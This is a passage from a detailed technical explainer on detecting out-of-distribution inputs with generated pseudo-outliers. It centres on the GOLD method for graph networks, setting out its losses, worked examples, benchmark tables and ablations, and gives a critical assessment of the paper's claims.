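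When Vernekar and colleagues trained all the networks together from the start, the samples landed near the data but covered only part of the boundary and showed little variety, even after much tuning. The generator's loss doesn't require full coverage, because samples clustered at one uncertain spot can satisfy both of its terms. The team expects the problem to be worse in higher dimensions.

Their other objection is that even when the outliers completely surround the data, the classifier can be confident about points far beyond them. Lee and colleagues had hoped that uncertainty at the boundary would spread to everything outside it. In a network with ReLU units, a common type that outputs zero for negative inputs, the logits eventually change linearly as an input moves away in a fixed direction. If two logits grow as 2t and t with distance t, the softmax confidence is 0.73 at t = 1 and above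 0.9999 at t = 10. Pixel values are bounded, so this argument does not apply directly to images, but in the team's two-dimensional tests the classifier was highly confident about many points far from the data.

Vernekar and colleagues recommend a separate "reject" class for outliers. With training outliers all around the data, this class also captured the distant test points, but they do not guarantee that it always will. In an earlier experiment, Lee and colleagues added an extra class to a CIFAR-10 classifier and used house numbers as the training outliers. At the 95% threshold, this classifier rejected none of the LSUN scenes, while a classifier trained with their own loss rejected 10.5%. They blamed overfitting to the training outliers. An extra class may therefore depend even more heavily on outliers that cover the boundary.

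To get better coverage, the group replaced the GAN with a VAE that also receives the class label, as they describe in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019). They assume that images lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the pixel space, and they make two kinds of outliers:

- Outliers off the surface come from moving a training image at right angles to it. The derivatives of the VAE's decoder give the directions along the surface, and the method picks a random direction perpendicular to all of them.
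- Outliers on the surface come from the edge of the VAE's code space. For each class, the method draws codes from an ellipsoid that encloses 95% of the training codes, then decodes them into images.

A classifier with a reject class then trains on both kinds. For a clothing classifier tested on handwritten digits, FPR95 was 4.1%, compared with 87.4% for Lee and colleagues' method. For a digit classifier tested on handwritten letters, FPR95 was 1.6%, against 31.0% for theirs.

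The advantage disappeared on a harder test, in which the classifier learned the digits 0 to 4 and had to reject 5 to 9. FPR95 was 23.0% for the new method, 21.9% for the GAN and 18.2% for ordinary softmax confidence. All the training images were greyscale, but full coverage was still computationally demanding. A digit image has 784 pixels and the VAE used 8 code dimensions, which leaves 776 independent directions off the surface at every training image.

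### GAN outliers compared with real ones

In the GOLD paper, Wang and colleagues name the methods of Dai and Lee as forerunners. They add that these methods have been shown not to match detectors exposed to real outliers, and they cite Du, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dream the Impossible*. That paper introduces Dream-OOD, which makes outlier images with a large pre-trained diffusion model. Its main results do include Lee and colleagues' GAN method, in per cent:

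| Training data | Method | FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | Softmax confidence | 48.1 | 90.0 | 87.6 |
| ImageNet-100 | GAN outliers | 85.4 | 67.0 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-100 | Dream-OOD | 38.8 | 92.0 | 87.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Softmax confidence | 80.2 | 76.5 | 79.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | GAN outliers | 87.4 | 69.2 | 70.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Dream-OOD | 40.3 | 90.2 | 78.9 |

The GAN method did worse than no outlier training. But these comparisons do not include a detector trained on real outliers, so they do not directly support the claim in the GOLD paper. They also omit Dai and colleagues' method, which was not designed for detection.

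Hendrycks and colleagues tested this directly by running Lee and colleagues' code with its default settings and evaluating a single model on every outlier set. On CIFAR-10, average AUROC was 88.1% for softmax confidence and 89.6% with GAN outliers. Training the GAN-trained network further on real outliers raised the average to 97.2%. On CIFAR-100, the three figures were 67.2%, 69.3% and 77.9%.

These real outliers came from the varied 80 Million Tiny Images collection, which probably explains why they beat the GAN on CIFAR-10 although images of house numbers had not. The two studies' results conflict on whether GAN outliers help at all on CIFAR-100. The accuracy loss of about nine points in Du and colleagues' comparison suggests that their joint training went badly. Hendrycks and colleagues did not try the method on larger images, because the GANs they used could not generate such images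 reliably.

### Exploiting an autoencoder's weakness

A 2024 method uses a similar alternation without a classifier or a GAN discriminator. An autoencoder compresses an input and then reconstructs it. Anomaly detectors often train one on normal data alone and flag any input that it reconstructs badly. The weakness of this approach is that autoencoders often reconstruct anomalies well too. Astrid, Zaheer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Autoencoder's Weakness to Generate Pseudo Anomalies*, train a second network to find such cases. It takes a normal input x and produces noise n, and the sum x + n serves as a pseudo-anomaly. With F as the autoencoder, the two losses, averaged over the elements of the input, are:

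noise generator loss = ‖ F(x + n) − (x + n) ‖² − λ · ‖ n ‖²

autoencoder loss on pseudo-anomalies = ‖ F(x + n) − x ‖²

The generator is trained to produce large noise that the autoencoder reproduces, while the autoencoder is trained to remove it. Suppose a normal pixel has the value 0.5, the noise adds 0.3, and λ is 0.1. If the autoencoder outputs 0.8, the generator's loss is −0.009 and the autoencoder's is 0.09. Once the autoencoder outputs 0.5, its loss is 0 and the generator's is 0.081, so the generator has to produce different noise to lower its loss again. Unlike Lee and colleagues' generator and classifier, these two networks are trained towards different targets for the same output.

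Astrid and colleagues compared this learned noise with random noise and with training on normal data alone. AUROC was as follows, in per cent, with the best of three random noise levels shown:

| Data | Normal data only | Random noise | Learned noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ped2 (video) | 92.5 | 93.3 | 94.6 |
| Avenue (video) | 81.5 | 82.1 | 83.2 |
| ShanghaiTech (video) | 71.3 | 71.9 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-10, one class as normal | 60.1 | 63.2 | 67.8 |

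The video figures are the best of five runs, and the gains on video are only about two points. Several methods designed for video score higher, including one that reaches 99.8% on Ped2, but many of them cannot process still images or network traffic.

The gain was largest on CIFAR-10, where the team set λ to 10. At that weight, larger noise lowers the generator's loss even when the autoencoder removes all of it, so the loss does little to keep the generator near the limit of what the autoencoder can reconstruct. The resulting pseudo-anomalies were heavily distorted images. The team suggests these worked well because the test anomalies, which came from different classes, were also far from the normal data.

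## How can outliers be made from the training data alone?

Like the autoencoder method of Astrid and colleagues, GOLD trains its generator only on familiar data, but it generates embeddings rather than inputs. Wang and colleagues wanted a method for graphs that needs no outside data. Recent image methods rely on generators such as Stable Diffusion, which was trained on huge collections of pictures, and no comparable general-purpose generator exists for graphs. Generating embeddings also avoids the need to produce nodes, features and edges that fit together. Each pseudo-outlier is a list of numbers, with 64 numbers per list in the main experiments.

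Training starts with a graph network, a small detector and a generator, all with random weights. It then repeats this round:

1. Run the graph network on the training graph and store the embedding of every familiar node.
2. Train the generator to imitate those embeddings while the graph network stays frozen.
3. Turn random noise into new embeddings with the generator and store them as pseudo-outliers.
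4. Train the graph network and the detector for a few passes while the pseudo-outliers stay fixed. The network learns to classify the familiar nodes, and both learn to give familiar nodes low energy and pseudo-outliers high energy.

The published algorithm computes the familiar embeddings once, at the start of the round. But an implementation has to recompute them in every pass of step 4, because the network's earlier layers can't learn from stored embeddings. Scoring new nodes uses only the network and the detector, so the generator adds no computation to detection.

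### From a node to an energy

The main experiments use a graph convolutional network (GCN) with two layers. Each layer computes new representations from old ones:

H_new = σ( D^(−1/2) · (A + I) · D^(−1/2) · H_old · W )

Each row of H_old represents one node. The matrix A has a 1 for every pair of nodes joined by an edge, and I links each node to itself. D holds the number of links per node and keeps well-connected nodes from dominating. W contains the learned weights, and σ is a simple non-linear function such as ReLU. The first layer produces the embeddings. The second produces the logits and normally omits σ so that they can be negative.

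Each node's logits give an energy e, by the same formula as for images. GOLD then smooths the energies along the edges, a step it takes from an earlier graph detector called GNNSafe:

new e = α · (old e) + (1 − α) · (average old e of the node's neighbours)

Wang and colleagues set α to 0.5 and apply the formula twice. Suppose a familiar node has an energy of −1.50 and its neighbours have energies of −4.04. The first application lowers the node's energy to −2.77. If the neighbours stay near −4.04, the second lowers it to about −3.4, so a detector with a threshold of −3 accepts a node it would have rejected before smoothing. Smoothing helps when neighbours tend to be of the same kind, but a single unfamiliar node at −1.50 among the same neighbours would also be accepted.

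### The imitation step

Wang and colleagues tried two kinds of generator, a variational autoencoder (VAE) and a latent diffusion model. The VAE encodes an embedding h as a random code c and minimises this loss:

VAE loss = average over ID embeddings of [ −log p(h | c) + KL( q(c | h) ‖ N(0, I) ) ]

Here q(c | h) is the encoder's distribution over codes for h. The first term is the reconstruction error, averaged over codes drawn from q(c | h), and the second keeps the codes close to the standard normal distribution N(0, I). The paper describes the generator as minimising this loss but prints it with the opposite sign.

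For the diffusion model, training mixes an embedding with random noise ε, in a proportion that depends on a step number t:

h_t = √ā_t · h + √(1 − ā_t) · ε

diffusion loss = average over h, ε and t of ‖ ε − G(h_t, t) ‖²

The network G predicts the noise. ā_t is the product of (1 − β) over the first t steps, where β rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. With 600 steps, the original embedding is scaled down to about 5% of its size in the last h_t. The number of steps needs to be chosen carefully, since on Twitch, a benchmark built from networks of streaming users, AUROC was 99.5% with 600 steps and 17.4% with 1,000.

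Neither loss contains an energy or a class label, and neither rewards unusual embeddings.

### The separation step

The graph network and the detector now minimise four losses. The first is the usual classification loss, the average of −log p_y(x) over labelled ID nodes.

The second is the margin penalty that Liu and colleagues introduced for real outliers, with generated embeddings in their place:

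margin loss = average over ID nodes of [ max(0, e − t_ID) ]² + average over pseudo-outliers of [ max(0, t_OOD − e) ]²

It penalises familiar nodes with energies above t_ID and pseudo-outliers with energies below t_OOD. For Twitch, Wang and colleagues tried values from −5 to −3 for t_ID and from 1 to 3 for t_OOD.

The other two losses involve the detector, a network of two or three fully connected layers. It receives a node's energy, a single number, and returns two logits: u_ID for "familiar" and u_out for "outlier". Softmax turns these into the probabilities P(ID) and P(out). The uncertainty loss, adapted from an image method called VOS, trains the detector to tell the two groups apart:

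uncertainty loss = average over ID nodes of [ −log P(ID) ] + average over pseudo-outliers of [ −log P(out) ]

The same two logits also define a second energy, which GOLD uses as its final score:

e′ = −log( exp(u_ID) + exp(u_out) )

The divergence loss pushes this transformed energy further apart than the original one:

divergence loss = average over ID nodes of [ max(0, e′ − e) ]² + average over pseudo-outliers of [ max(0, e − e′) ]²

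A familiar node incurs no divergence penalty once its transformed energy is at or below its original energy. For a pseudo-outlier, the transformed energy has to be at or above the original. The following made-up values show why GOLD needs this loss in addition to the uncertainty loss:

| Example | e | u_ID, u_out | Uncertainty loss | e′ | Divergence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar node | −2.61 | 3, 0 | 0.05 | −3.05 | 0 |
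| Pseudo-outlier, large u_out | −1.64 | −1, 3 | 0.02 | −3.02 | 1.90 |
| Pseudo-outlier, moderate u_out | −1.64 | −1, 1 | 0.13 | −1.13 | 0 |

In the second row, the detector classifies the pseudo-outlier correctly and confidently. But a large logit for either class lowers the transformed energy, so the pseudo-outlier scores nearly the same as the familiar node. The divergence loss penalises this similarity. The moderate logits in the third row give a slightly higher uncertainty loss but a much wider gap in e′.

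In each pass, the algorithm first updates the network on the classification loss. It then updates the network and the detector on a weighted sum of the other three:

separation loss = μ · margin loss + λ · uncertainty loss + γ · divergence loss

The margin and divergence terms above reverse the paper's signs. For familiar nodes, the paper maximises max(0, t_ID − e) and max(0, e − e′). With t_ID at −3, a familiar node at −2.6 would then get no push, although its energy is too high, while a node at −4 would have its energy lowered without limit. Minimising the printed terms would also fail, because it would raise the node at −4 back to −3. The versions above are inferred from the paper's stated aims, and the margin loss matches Liu and colleagues' original, but it is worth comparing them with the released code before reimplementing GOLD.

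Wang and colleagues added the detector because energies computed from many class logits, or from classes that the network confuses, tend to overlap, but this doesn't fully explain how the detector helps. If it works on the smoothed energies, as the paper's notation implies, then e′ depends only on e. If e′ also always increases with e, both scores rank the nodes in the same order and give the same AUROC and FPR95. The detector can therefore improve these measures only by learning a non-monotonic function of e or by improving the network's own energies during training. The paper's ablation removes the detector from training and scoring together, so it can't show which of these effects matters.

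### Why near-copies become useful outliers

In GOLD, the generated outliers are near-copies of the training data's embeddings from the start of the round. They stay fixed while the encoder (all layers before the last) moves the familiar embeddings elsewhere. Without this movement, labelling near-copies of the training data as outliers would seem self-defeating, given what Dai and colleagues showed about perfect generators.

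The copies enter the network after the encoder, so their loss terms directly change only the final layer and the detector. Those changes alter which embeddings have low energy, and the familiar nodes' loss terms then move the encoder accordingly.

A network with one-dimensional embeddings can illustrate a round. The graph has no edges, and each node has a single feature x, which is 1 for class A and −1 for class B. The encoder computes h = w · x with w = 2, so the familiar embeddings are 2 and −2. The final layer computes the logits h + b and −h + b, with b = 0. Raising b lowers the energy of every input equally.

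In the imitation step, the generator learns to produce embeddings at 2 and −2. Familiar nodes and copies all have an energy of −2.02. The separation step then minimises the margin loss with t_ID = −3 and t_OOD = −1. The example leaves out the detector, and also the classification loss, which is only 0.02 at the start. With a learning rate of 0.25, gradient descent gives:

| Stage | Familiar embeddings | b | Energy of familiar nodes | Energy of copies at ±2 |
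|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ±2.00 | 0.00 | −2.02 | −2.02 |
| After 1 step | ±2.47 | −0.02 | −2.46 | −2.00 |
| After 2 steps | ±2.74 | −0.25 | −2.49 | −1.77 |
| After 3 steps | ±2.99 | −0.38 | −2.61 | −1.64 |
| After many steps | ±4.02 | −1.02 | −3.00 | −1.00 |

Increasing either w or b lowers the familiar nodes' term. Increasing b would also lower the copies' energy, so the copies' term counteracts it. That leaves the increase in w, which moves the familiar embeddings outwards. Without the copies, the first step would also have raised b to 0.49, and the energy at the old positions would have dropped to −2.51 instead of staying near −2.

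After many steps, both terms reach zero and the copies no longer contribute to training. A new imitation step makes the copies hard to tell from the familiar nodes again. If separation had stopped after three steps, the retrained generator would produce embeddings near 2.99 and −2.99. These would have the same energy as the familiar nodes, −2.61, so the next separation step would move the familiar embeddings further.

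Training makes real outliers easier to detect only if the network places them on the side that the familiar embeddings have moved away from. In the example, an unfamiliar node with x = 0.5 has an energy of −1.13 at the start and −1.16 after three steps. Familiar nodes drop from −2.02 to −2.61, so the gap grows from 0.89 to 1.45. An unfamiliar node with x = 1.2 also moves outwards, and its energy falls from −2.41 to −3.21. It already looked more familiar than the training data, and the round widens that difference. No copy lies on the same side as this node, and none of the losses ensures that one will. Vernekar and colleagues' objection that GAN samples cover only part of the boundary therefore applies here too.

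On the Twitch benchmark, at least, training with pseudo-outliers separated the real outliers from the familiar nodes, but it took more than one round. Wang and colleagues plotted the transformed energies at four points in training. After the first imitation step, the energies of familiar nodes, pseudo-outliers and real outliers overlapped. By epoch 14, the separation step had moved the pseudo-outliers away, but the real outliers still overlapped with the familiar nodes. Retraining the generator at epoch 15 brought the pseudo-outliers back towards the familiar nodes. By epoch 22, after another separation step, the real outliers were well apart from the familiar nodes and had energies similar to those of the pseudo-outliers.

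### Generated embeddings have no edges

The final layer of a GCN combines each node's embedding with its neighbours' embeddings, and smoothing does the same with energies. A generated embedding has no neighbours, and the paper does not explain how to compute its logits or energy. The choice of method could affect what the network learns.

One option is to treat each generated embedding as an isolated node, linked only to itself, so that the final layer simply multiplies the embedding by its weights. Smoothing is then a problem, because the average energy of zero neighbours is undefined. Code that replaces this average with zero would halve the energy at each application. After two applications, a perfect copy at −4.04 would end up at −1.01 and look like an outlier before the network had learned anything. Skipping the smoothing for generated embeddings avoids this, but then only the familiar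 nodes would have smoothed energies.

Alternatively, one could generate one embedding per node and keep the graph's existing edges. Both operations would then work unchanged. But the generator draws each embedding independently, while real neighbours are often alike. The final layer would therefore mix embeddings from different classes, which tends to produce smaller logits and higher energies. The network could then identify pseudo-outliers by their mismatched neighbours rather than by the embeddings themselves. Such outliers might still help detect nodes with unusual connections, but Wang and colleagues describe a different mechanism.

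### Two objectives and no natural end

In a zero-sum game, two players act on the same quantity, and whatever one gains the other loses. Wang and colleagues' printed objective has this form:

min over the generator, max over the network and detector, of [ imitation loss + classification term + separation term ]

The last two terms keep the paper's signs, so larger values are better for the network. Taken literally, the formula would reward the network for making its embeddings hard to imitate and the generator for producing embeddings that are hard to separate. Because the sum includes the classification term, it would even reward the generator for making familiar nodes hard to classify, although the generator has no influence on that term.

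The algorithm does none of this, because neither side trains on the other's loss. The two sides minimise different functions, and lowering one need not raise the other by the same amount, so results about the equilibria of zero-sum games do not apply.

There is also no obvious point at which the generator and the detector both meet their objectives. After a perfect imitation step, the familiar and generated embeddings have the same distribution, so the detector can't distinguish them better than chance. After a good separation step, the generator's samples are out of date. Training should therefore be stopped after a separation step, when the energies are apart. Wang and colleagues also stop early if accuracy on familiar nodes starts to drop significantly.

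How long each step lasts matters for the same reason. Too little training leaves the generator with poor imitations, while too much separation pushes the familiar embeddings so far away that the copies become trivial to recognise. The paper gives these settings, some of which vary by dataset:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Graph network | 2 layers, 64 hidden units |
| Generator passes per round | 100, 200, 600 or 800 |
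| Network and detector passes per round | 5 to 20 |
| Weights μ, λ and γ | 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1 or 1.5 |
| Detector | 2 or 3 layers of 128, 256 or 512 units |
| VAE | 2 layers, with 512 units in the encoder and 256 in the decoder |
| Diffusion model | 600, 800 or 1,000 steps; 2 or 3 layers of 128, 256 or 512 units |
| Optimiser | Adam |

### What Proposition 1 assumes

According to Proposition 1, gradient descent on the uncertainty and divergence losses together lowers the transformed energy e′ for familiar nodes and raises it for pseudo-outliers, with the original energy e as the bound.

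The proof sets both weights, λ and γ, to 1 and drops the squares from the divergence loss. One can follow its argument by looking at how a small step of gradient descent would change the detector's two logits if they could move freely. When the divergence penalty is active, the changes are proportional to these values:

| Example | Change in u_ID | Change in u_out | Effect on e′ |
|---|---|---|---|
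| Familiar node | +1 | 0 | Falls |
| Pseudo-outlier | −2 · P(ID) | 1 − 2 · P(out) | Rises |

For a familiar node, the two losses' effects on u_out cancel and only u_ID increases, which lowers the energy. For a pseudo-outlier with P(out) = 0.8, u_ID changes by −0.4 and u_out by −0.6, which raises the energy. The uncertainty loss alone would change u_ID by −0.2 and u_out by +0.2. The pseudo-outlier's energy would then fall, because the change in u_out affects the energy more when P(out) is larger than P(ID).

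The proof assumes that P(out) is above 0.5 for pseudo-outliers, which means the detector already classifies them correctly. This is least plausible at the start of a separation step, when a good copy has almost the same energy as a familiar node. Energy is the detector's only input, so it has to give both the same answer and misclassifies one of them. The detector's weights are also shared across all nodes, so an update that helps one group can undo part of the change for the other.

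The printed divergence loss has another problem. The proof uses its gradient where e′ is already below e for familiar nodes, and maximisation there would lower e′ without bound. If the hinges are reversed, the same algebra applies where e′ is still above e, and the divergence penalty stops once e′ reaches e. This fits the proposition's wording better and is another reason to think the printed signs are a mistake.

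The proposition also covers only the detector's weights and treats the original energies as fixed, but training changes those energies too. The divergence penalty for a familiar node can therefore shrink because e rises towards e′, which is the wrong direction. The margin loss counteracts this by penalising familiar energies above t_ID, and an implementation could prevent it by treating e as a constant in the divergence loss. Because the proof does not involve the encoder, Proposition 1 does not establish that familiar embeddings move away from their copies. The whole method depends on that step, and the evidence for it is experimental.

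## How well do generated outliers work on graphs?

Wang and colleagues compared GOLD with twelve other detectors on five public graphs. GOLD's results ranged from nearly perfect on Twitch, with an FPR95 of 1.78%, to poor on Arxiv, a graph of research papers, with an FPR95 of 80.57%.

### Five graphs and their outliers

| Graph | Nodes and edges | Classes | Test outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitch | 9,498 users of the German network, joined by follows | 2 (streams mature content or not) | Users of the Spanish, French and Russian networks |
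| Cora | 2,708 papers, joined by citations | 7 subjects | Two altered copies of the graph; held-out subjects |
| Amazon | 7,650 products, joined if often bought together | 8 categories | Two altered copies; held-out categories |
| Coauthor | 18,333 computer scientists, joined by joint papers | 15 fields | Two altered copies; held-out fields |
| Arxiv | 53,160 papers from before 2015, joined by citations | 40 subjects | Papers from 2018, 2019 and 2020 |

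Cora, Amazon and Coauthor contain no natural outliers, so the benchmark makes them in three ways. The first copies the graph and changes its edges, which leaves the copy of Cora with 6,696 edges instead of 10,556. The second copies the graph and keeps its edges but gives the nodes blended features. The third, the only one whose outliers are real data, removes some classes from training and uses their nodes as outliers.

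In most of these tests, the outliers still have a correct label. A paper from 2019 belongs to one of the same 40 subjects, and a French user either streams mature content or doesn't. These outliers are closer to the car in the snow than to the deer, so the tests could also measure whether a network classifies them correctly. The GOLD paper measures accuracy only on familiar nodes.

All twelve baselines use the same two-layer graph convolutional network as GOLD. Eight of them train on familiar data alone. The strongest of these are GNNSafe, which smooths energies along the edges, and NODESafe, which adds penalties on extreme energies. The other four also train on real outliers, and include versions of these two methods called GNNSafe++ and NODESafe++.

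### Large gains on Twitch, small ones elsewhere

The table gives AUROC and then FPR95, in per cent, averaged over each graph's test sets. GOLD uses its diffusion model here.

| Graph | GNNSafe | NODESafe | GNNSafe++ (real outliers) | NODESafe++ (real outliers) | GOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitch | 66.82 / 76.24 | 89.99 / 47.00 | 95.36 / 33.57 | 98.50 / 3.43 | 99.46 / 1.78 |
| Cora | 91.25 / 47.38 | 94.39 / 26.04 | 92.98 / 38.44 | 95.36 / 20.20 | 95.84 / 17.83 |
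| Amazon | 98.49 / 2.30 | – | 98.99 / 2.10 | – | 98.81 / 2.07 |
| Coauthor | 98.82 / 4.28 | – | 99.28 / 3.18 | – | 99.00 / 3.16 |
| Arxiv | 71.06 / 87.01 | 72.44 / 84.27 | 74.77 / 77.43 | 75.49 / 75.24 | 73.90 / 80.57 |

Ordinary scores do poorly on Twitch. Softmax confidence tended to be higher for foreign users than for German ones, giving an AUROC of 33.59%, and plain energy was near chance at 51.24%. Smoothing helped, but GNNSafe still classified about three-quarters of the outliers as in-distribution.

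The paper's headline result is that GOLD lowers FPR95 to 1.78%, from 33.57% for GNNSafe++. NODESafe++ had already reached 3.43%, so GOLD improves on the best earlier detector by less than two points. The gain is still notable because NODESafe++ was trained on real outliers and GOLD was not.

On Arxiv, GOLD beat the methods that don't train on real outliers but fell behind GNNSafe++ and NODESafe++, which do. It detected later papers more easily, with an AUROC of 69.74% for papers from 2018 and 79.50% for those from 2020. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the weak result. First, real outliers carry information about how papers change over time, which a generator trained on old papers lacks. Second, the network classifies only about half of the familiar papers correctly, which limits the embeddings the generator can imitate.

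The averages for Cora, Amazon and Coauthor combine easy and hard tests. Separated by type of outlier, the FPR95 figures are:

| Graph | Outliers | GNNSafe | GNNSafe++ | GOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Changed edges | 73.15 | 53.51 | 21.86 |
| Cora | Blended features | 38.92 | 27.73 | 14.35 |
| Cora | Held-out subjects | 30.83 | 34.08 | 17.28 |
| Amazon | Changed edges | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
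| Amazon | Blended features | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Amazon | Held-out categories | 6.59 | 6.18 | 6.06 |
| Coauthor | Changed edges | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Coauthor | Blended features | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Coauthor | Held-out fields | 12.06 | 9.43 | 9.46 |

GNNSafe already detected nearly all the artificial outliers on Amazon and Coauthor, so GOLD could barely improve on it. When the outliers were real held-out classes, GOLD clearly helped on Cora, helped somewhat on Coauthor and made little difference on Amazon.

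GOLD is usually somewhat less accurate than GNNSafe on familiar nodes. Its accuracy was 68.49% versus 70.40% on Twitch and 50.59% versus 53.39% on Arxiv, and it was lower by less than a percentage point on Amazon and Coauthor. On Cora, GOLD was more accurate, at 81.66% versus 80.37%.

GOLD also takes longer to train. On one graphics card, training on Twitch took 9.0 seconds, compared with 2.4 for GNNSafe and 4.7 for GNNSafe++. Training on Arxiv took 245 seconds, compared with 85 and 132, and used about three times as much memory as either of the other methods.

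With a VAE as the generator, training takes about as long as GNNSafe's, and Twitch results stay strong, with an FPR95 of 3.03%. But on Cora the VAE version's AUROC is 89.96%, below GNNSafe's, and its accuracy is only 76.79%, so the choice of generator affects results on some graphs.

GOLD kept its advantage on Twitch when two other designs replaced the graph convolutional network. With a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, GOLD's FPR95 was 1.42%, compared with 20.43% for GNNSafe++. With MixHop, it was 17.98%, compared with 33.46% for GNNSafe++.

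### Does the generator have to keep learning?

To find out whether the alternation matters, Wang and colleagues trained a diffusion model once, on the embeddings of an already trained network, and never updated it. One variant drew a single set of pseudo-outliers from this model. Another drew a fresh set in every round. A third replaced the generated embeddings with real outliers and kept the rest of GOLD. AUROC was as follows, in per cent:

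| Source of outliers | Twitch | Cora | Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GNNSafe) | 66.82 | 91.25 | 71.06 |
| Fixed generator, one set | 84.59 | 89.64 | 69.76 |
| Fixed generator, fresh sets | 84.33 | 92.83 | 72.15 |
| Retrained generator (GOLD) | 99.46 | 95.84 | 73.90 |
| Real outliers | 97.58 | 95.59 | 78.90 |

On Twitch, drawing fresh samples from the fixed generator added nothing, but retraining the generator added 15 points. This is the clearest evidence that the generator has to adapt as the network changes. On Cora and Arxiv, drawing fresh samples without retraining accounted for just over half of full GOLD's gain over a single fixed set. On both datasets, the single fixed set did slightly worse than GNNSafe, which uses no outliers.

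The paper's energy plots suggest why a fixed generator fails. The network learns to push the energies of the generated outliers far from those of familiar nodes, but the energies of real outliers still overlap with those of familiar nodes. The generated outliers are then too easy to recognise for the network to learn more from them.

Surprisingly, generated outliers beat real ones on Twitch. Nearly all the difference comes from the French network, where FPR95 was 40.62% with real outliers and 3.77% with generated ones. On the Russian network the two were equal, at about 1.15%. This fits the worry that collected outliers may resemble some future outliers and not others. Real outliers did five points better than generated ones on Arxiv, where they reflected the relevant change.

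The last row also shows that GOLD's losses and detector are useful even without its generator. On Arxiv, they achieved a higher AUROC with real outliers than GNNSafe++ or NODESafe++ did.

### What the divergence loss adds

Wang and colleagues also trained GOLD with different combinations of its three separation losses. AUROC was as follows, in per cent:

| Losses used | Twitch | Cora | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
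| None | 66.5 | 61.1 | 64.2 |
| Uncertainty | 10.2 | 70.8 | 67.2 |
| Margin | 78.0 | 66.0 | 48.6 |
| Divergence | 69.0 | 84.4 | 97.7 |
| Uncertainty and margin | 76.9 | 34.6 | 71.2 |
| Uncertainty and divergence | 64.4 | 84.0 | 97.9 |
| Margin and divergence | 89.6 | 93.3 | 98.0 |
| All three | 99.5 | 95.8 | 98.8 |

Two entries differ from the paper's summary table, which lists 86.4 for Twitch with none of the losses and 94.0 for Cora with the uncertainty and divergence losses. The values here are averages of the paper's results for the separate test sets.

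An AUROC of 10.2% means the detector separated the two groups well but ranked them backwards. Reversing its score would give 89.8%. The divergence loss is meant to prevent this failure. Without it, an outlier that the detector recognises confidently can get a low transformed energy. Leaving out the divergence loss hurt performance on all three graphs.

Some of the low figures probably have a simpler cause, which is that the detector was never trained. With the margin loss alone, the AUROCs on Cora's three tests were 94.7%, 10.4% and 92.9%. The margin loss doesn't train the detector, so the detector would keep its random starting weights. If the energy still passes through the detector to give the final score, those random weights can reverse the ranking by chance.

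Another ablation supports this explanation. When Wang and colleagues removed the detector and scored nodes by the network's own energies, the same three tests gave 93.3%, 95.2% and 91.7%. The network therefore separates the groups better without the divergence loss than the table of losses suggests. It is fairer to compare full GOLD with the version without a detector. Over that version, the detector and its two losses added 22 points on Twitch, but only 2 on Cora and 4 on Arxiv.

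### How secure are the comparisons?

Wang and colleagues tuned several of GOLD's settings, including the energy margins and the loss weights, separately for each graph. They do not say which data they used to choose these settings. If they used the test outliers, the results are too optimistic, as with Lee and colleagues' method.

The choice matters because detection can collapse without any warning from the familiar data. The paper varies the number of diffusion steps on Twitch:

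| Diffusion steps | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy on familiar nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 96.59 | 18.23 | 69.43 |
| 500 | 95.15 | 21.32 | 68.99 |
| 600 | 99.46 | 1.78 | 68.49 |
| 700 | 98.80 | 4.07 | 68.09 |
| 800 | 92.02 | 66.94 | 68.85 |
| 1,000 | 17.35 | 99.57 | 71.20 |

Someone with no real outliers who tuned for accuracy would pick 1,000 steps, which gave the worst outlier detection in the table. Detection is also sensitive to the noise schedule. Changing the final noise level from 0.02 to 0.005 or 0.1 lowered AUROC to 85.91% or 82.02%, respectively. A user would need another way to choose these settings, and the paper doesn't offer one.

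The baseline results are uncertain too. GOLD's paper copies NODESafe's main results from the paper that introduced it. Three of GOLD's four authors, Wang, Qiu and Huang, later ran NODESafe themselves for *What Information Matters?* (2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML that presents another detector, TIDE. On Twitch, they obtained an AUROC of 66.48% for NODESafe, rather than the reported 89.99%, and 76.79% for NODESafe++, rather than 98.50%. They mention software versions, differences in the data and unpublished settings as possible reasons.

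If the new figures are right, GOLD's lead on Twitch is much larger than its own paper reports, but under the old figures, NODESafe++ nearly matches GOLD. GNNSafe's results were more stable, with an AUROC of 66.33% in the later runs.

GOLD's experiments also omit every method that synthesises outliers for images, on the grounds that applying them to graphs is not straightforward. That is a good reason to exclude methods that generate whole images, but it is less convincing for VOS, the source of GOLD's uncertainty loss. VOS samples embeddings from unlikely regions of a Gaussian distribution. Node embeddings are also lists of numbers, so a similar rule could produce pseudo-outliers for a graph. Without that comparison, the experiments can't show whether a generator's benefits justify the extra training.

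### TIDE: similar results without outliers

TIDE tries to improve the embeddings instead of generating outliers. It builds on the idea that a network can predict a node's class from the node's features, from its connections, or from how the two fit together. In a citation graph, a network that relies only on a paper's words will be confident about a paper with familiar words and very unusual citations. It would be less confident if it relied on how the words and citations fit together.

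TIDE therefore trains three networks. The main one receives both features and edges, the second receives only the features, and the third receives the edges with every node's features set to 1. Penalties on shared information reduce the overlap between what the networks encode, so that the second and third capture the signals that come from features alone or edges alone. After training, TIDE discards those two and uses the main network's smoothed energies as its score.

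Each network also has an information bottleneck, a training objective that favours embeddings which predict the label but retain little else about the input. For the main network, it is:

maximise I(Z; Y) − β · I(X, A; Z)

Here Z is the embedding, Y the label, X the features and A the edges. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The weight β sets how strongly training compresses the input. Exact mutual information is too hard to compute, so TIDE replaces the first term with a classification loss and the second with a penalty that keeps embeddings close to a fixed distribution, much as a VAE does with its codes.

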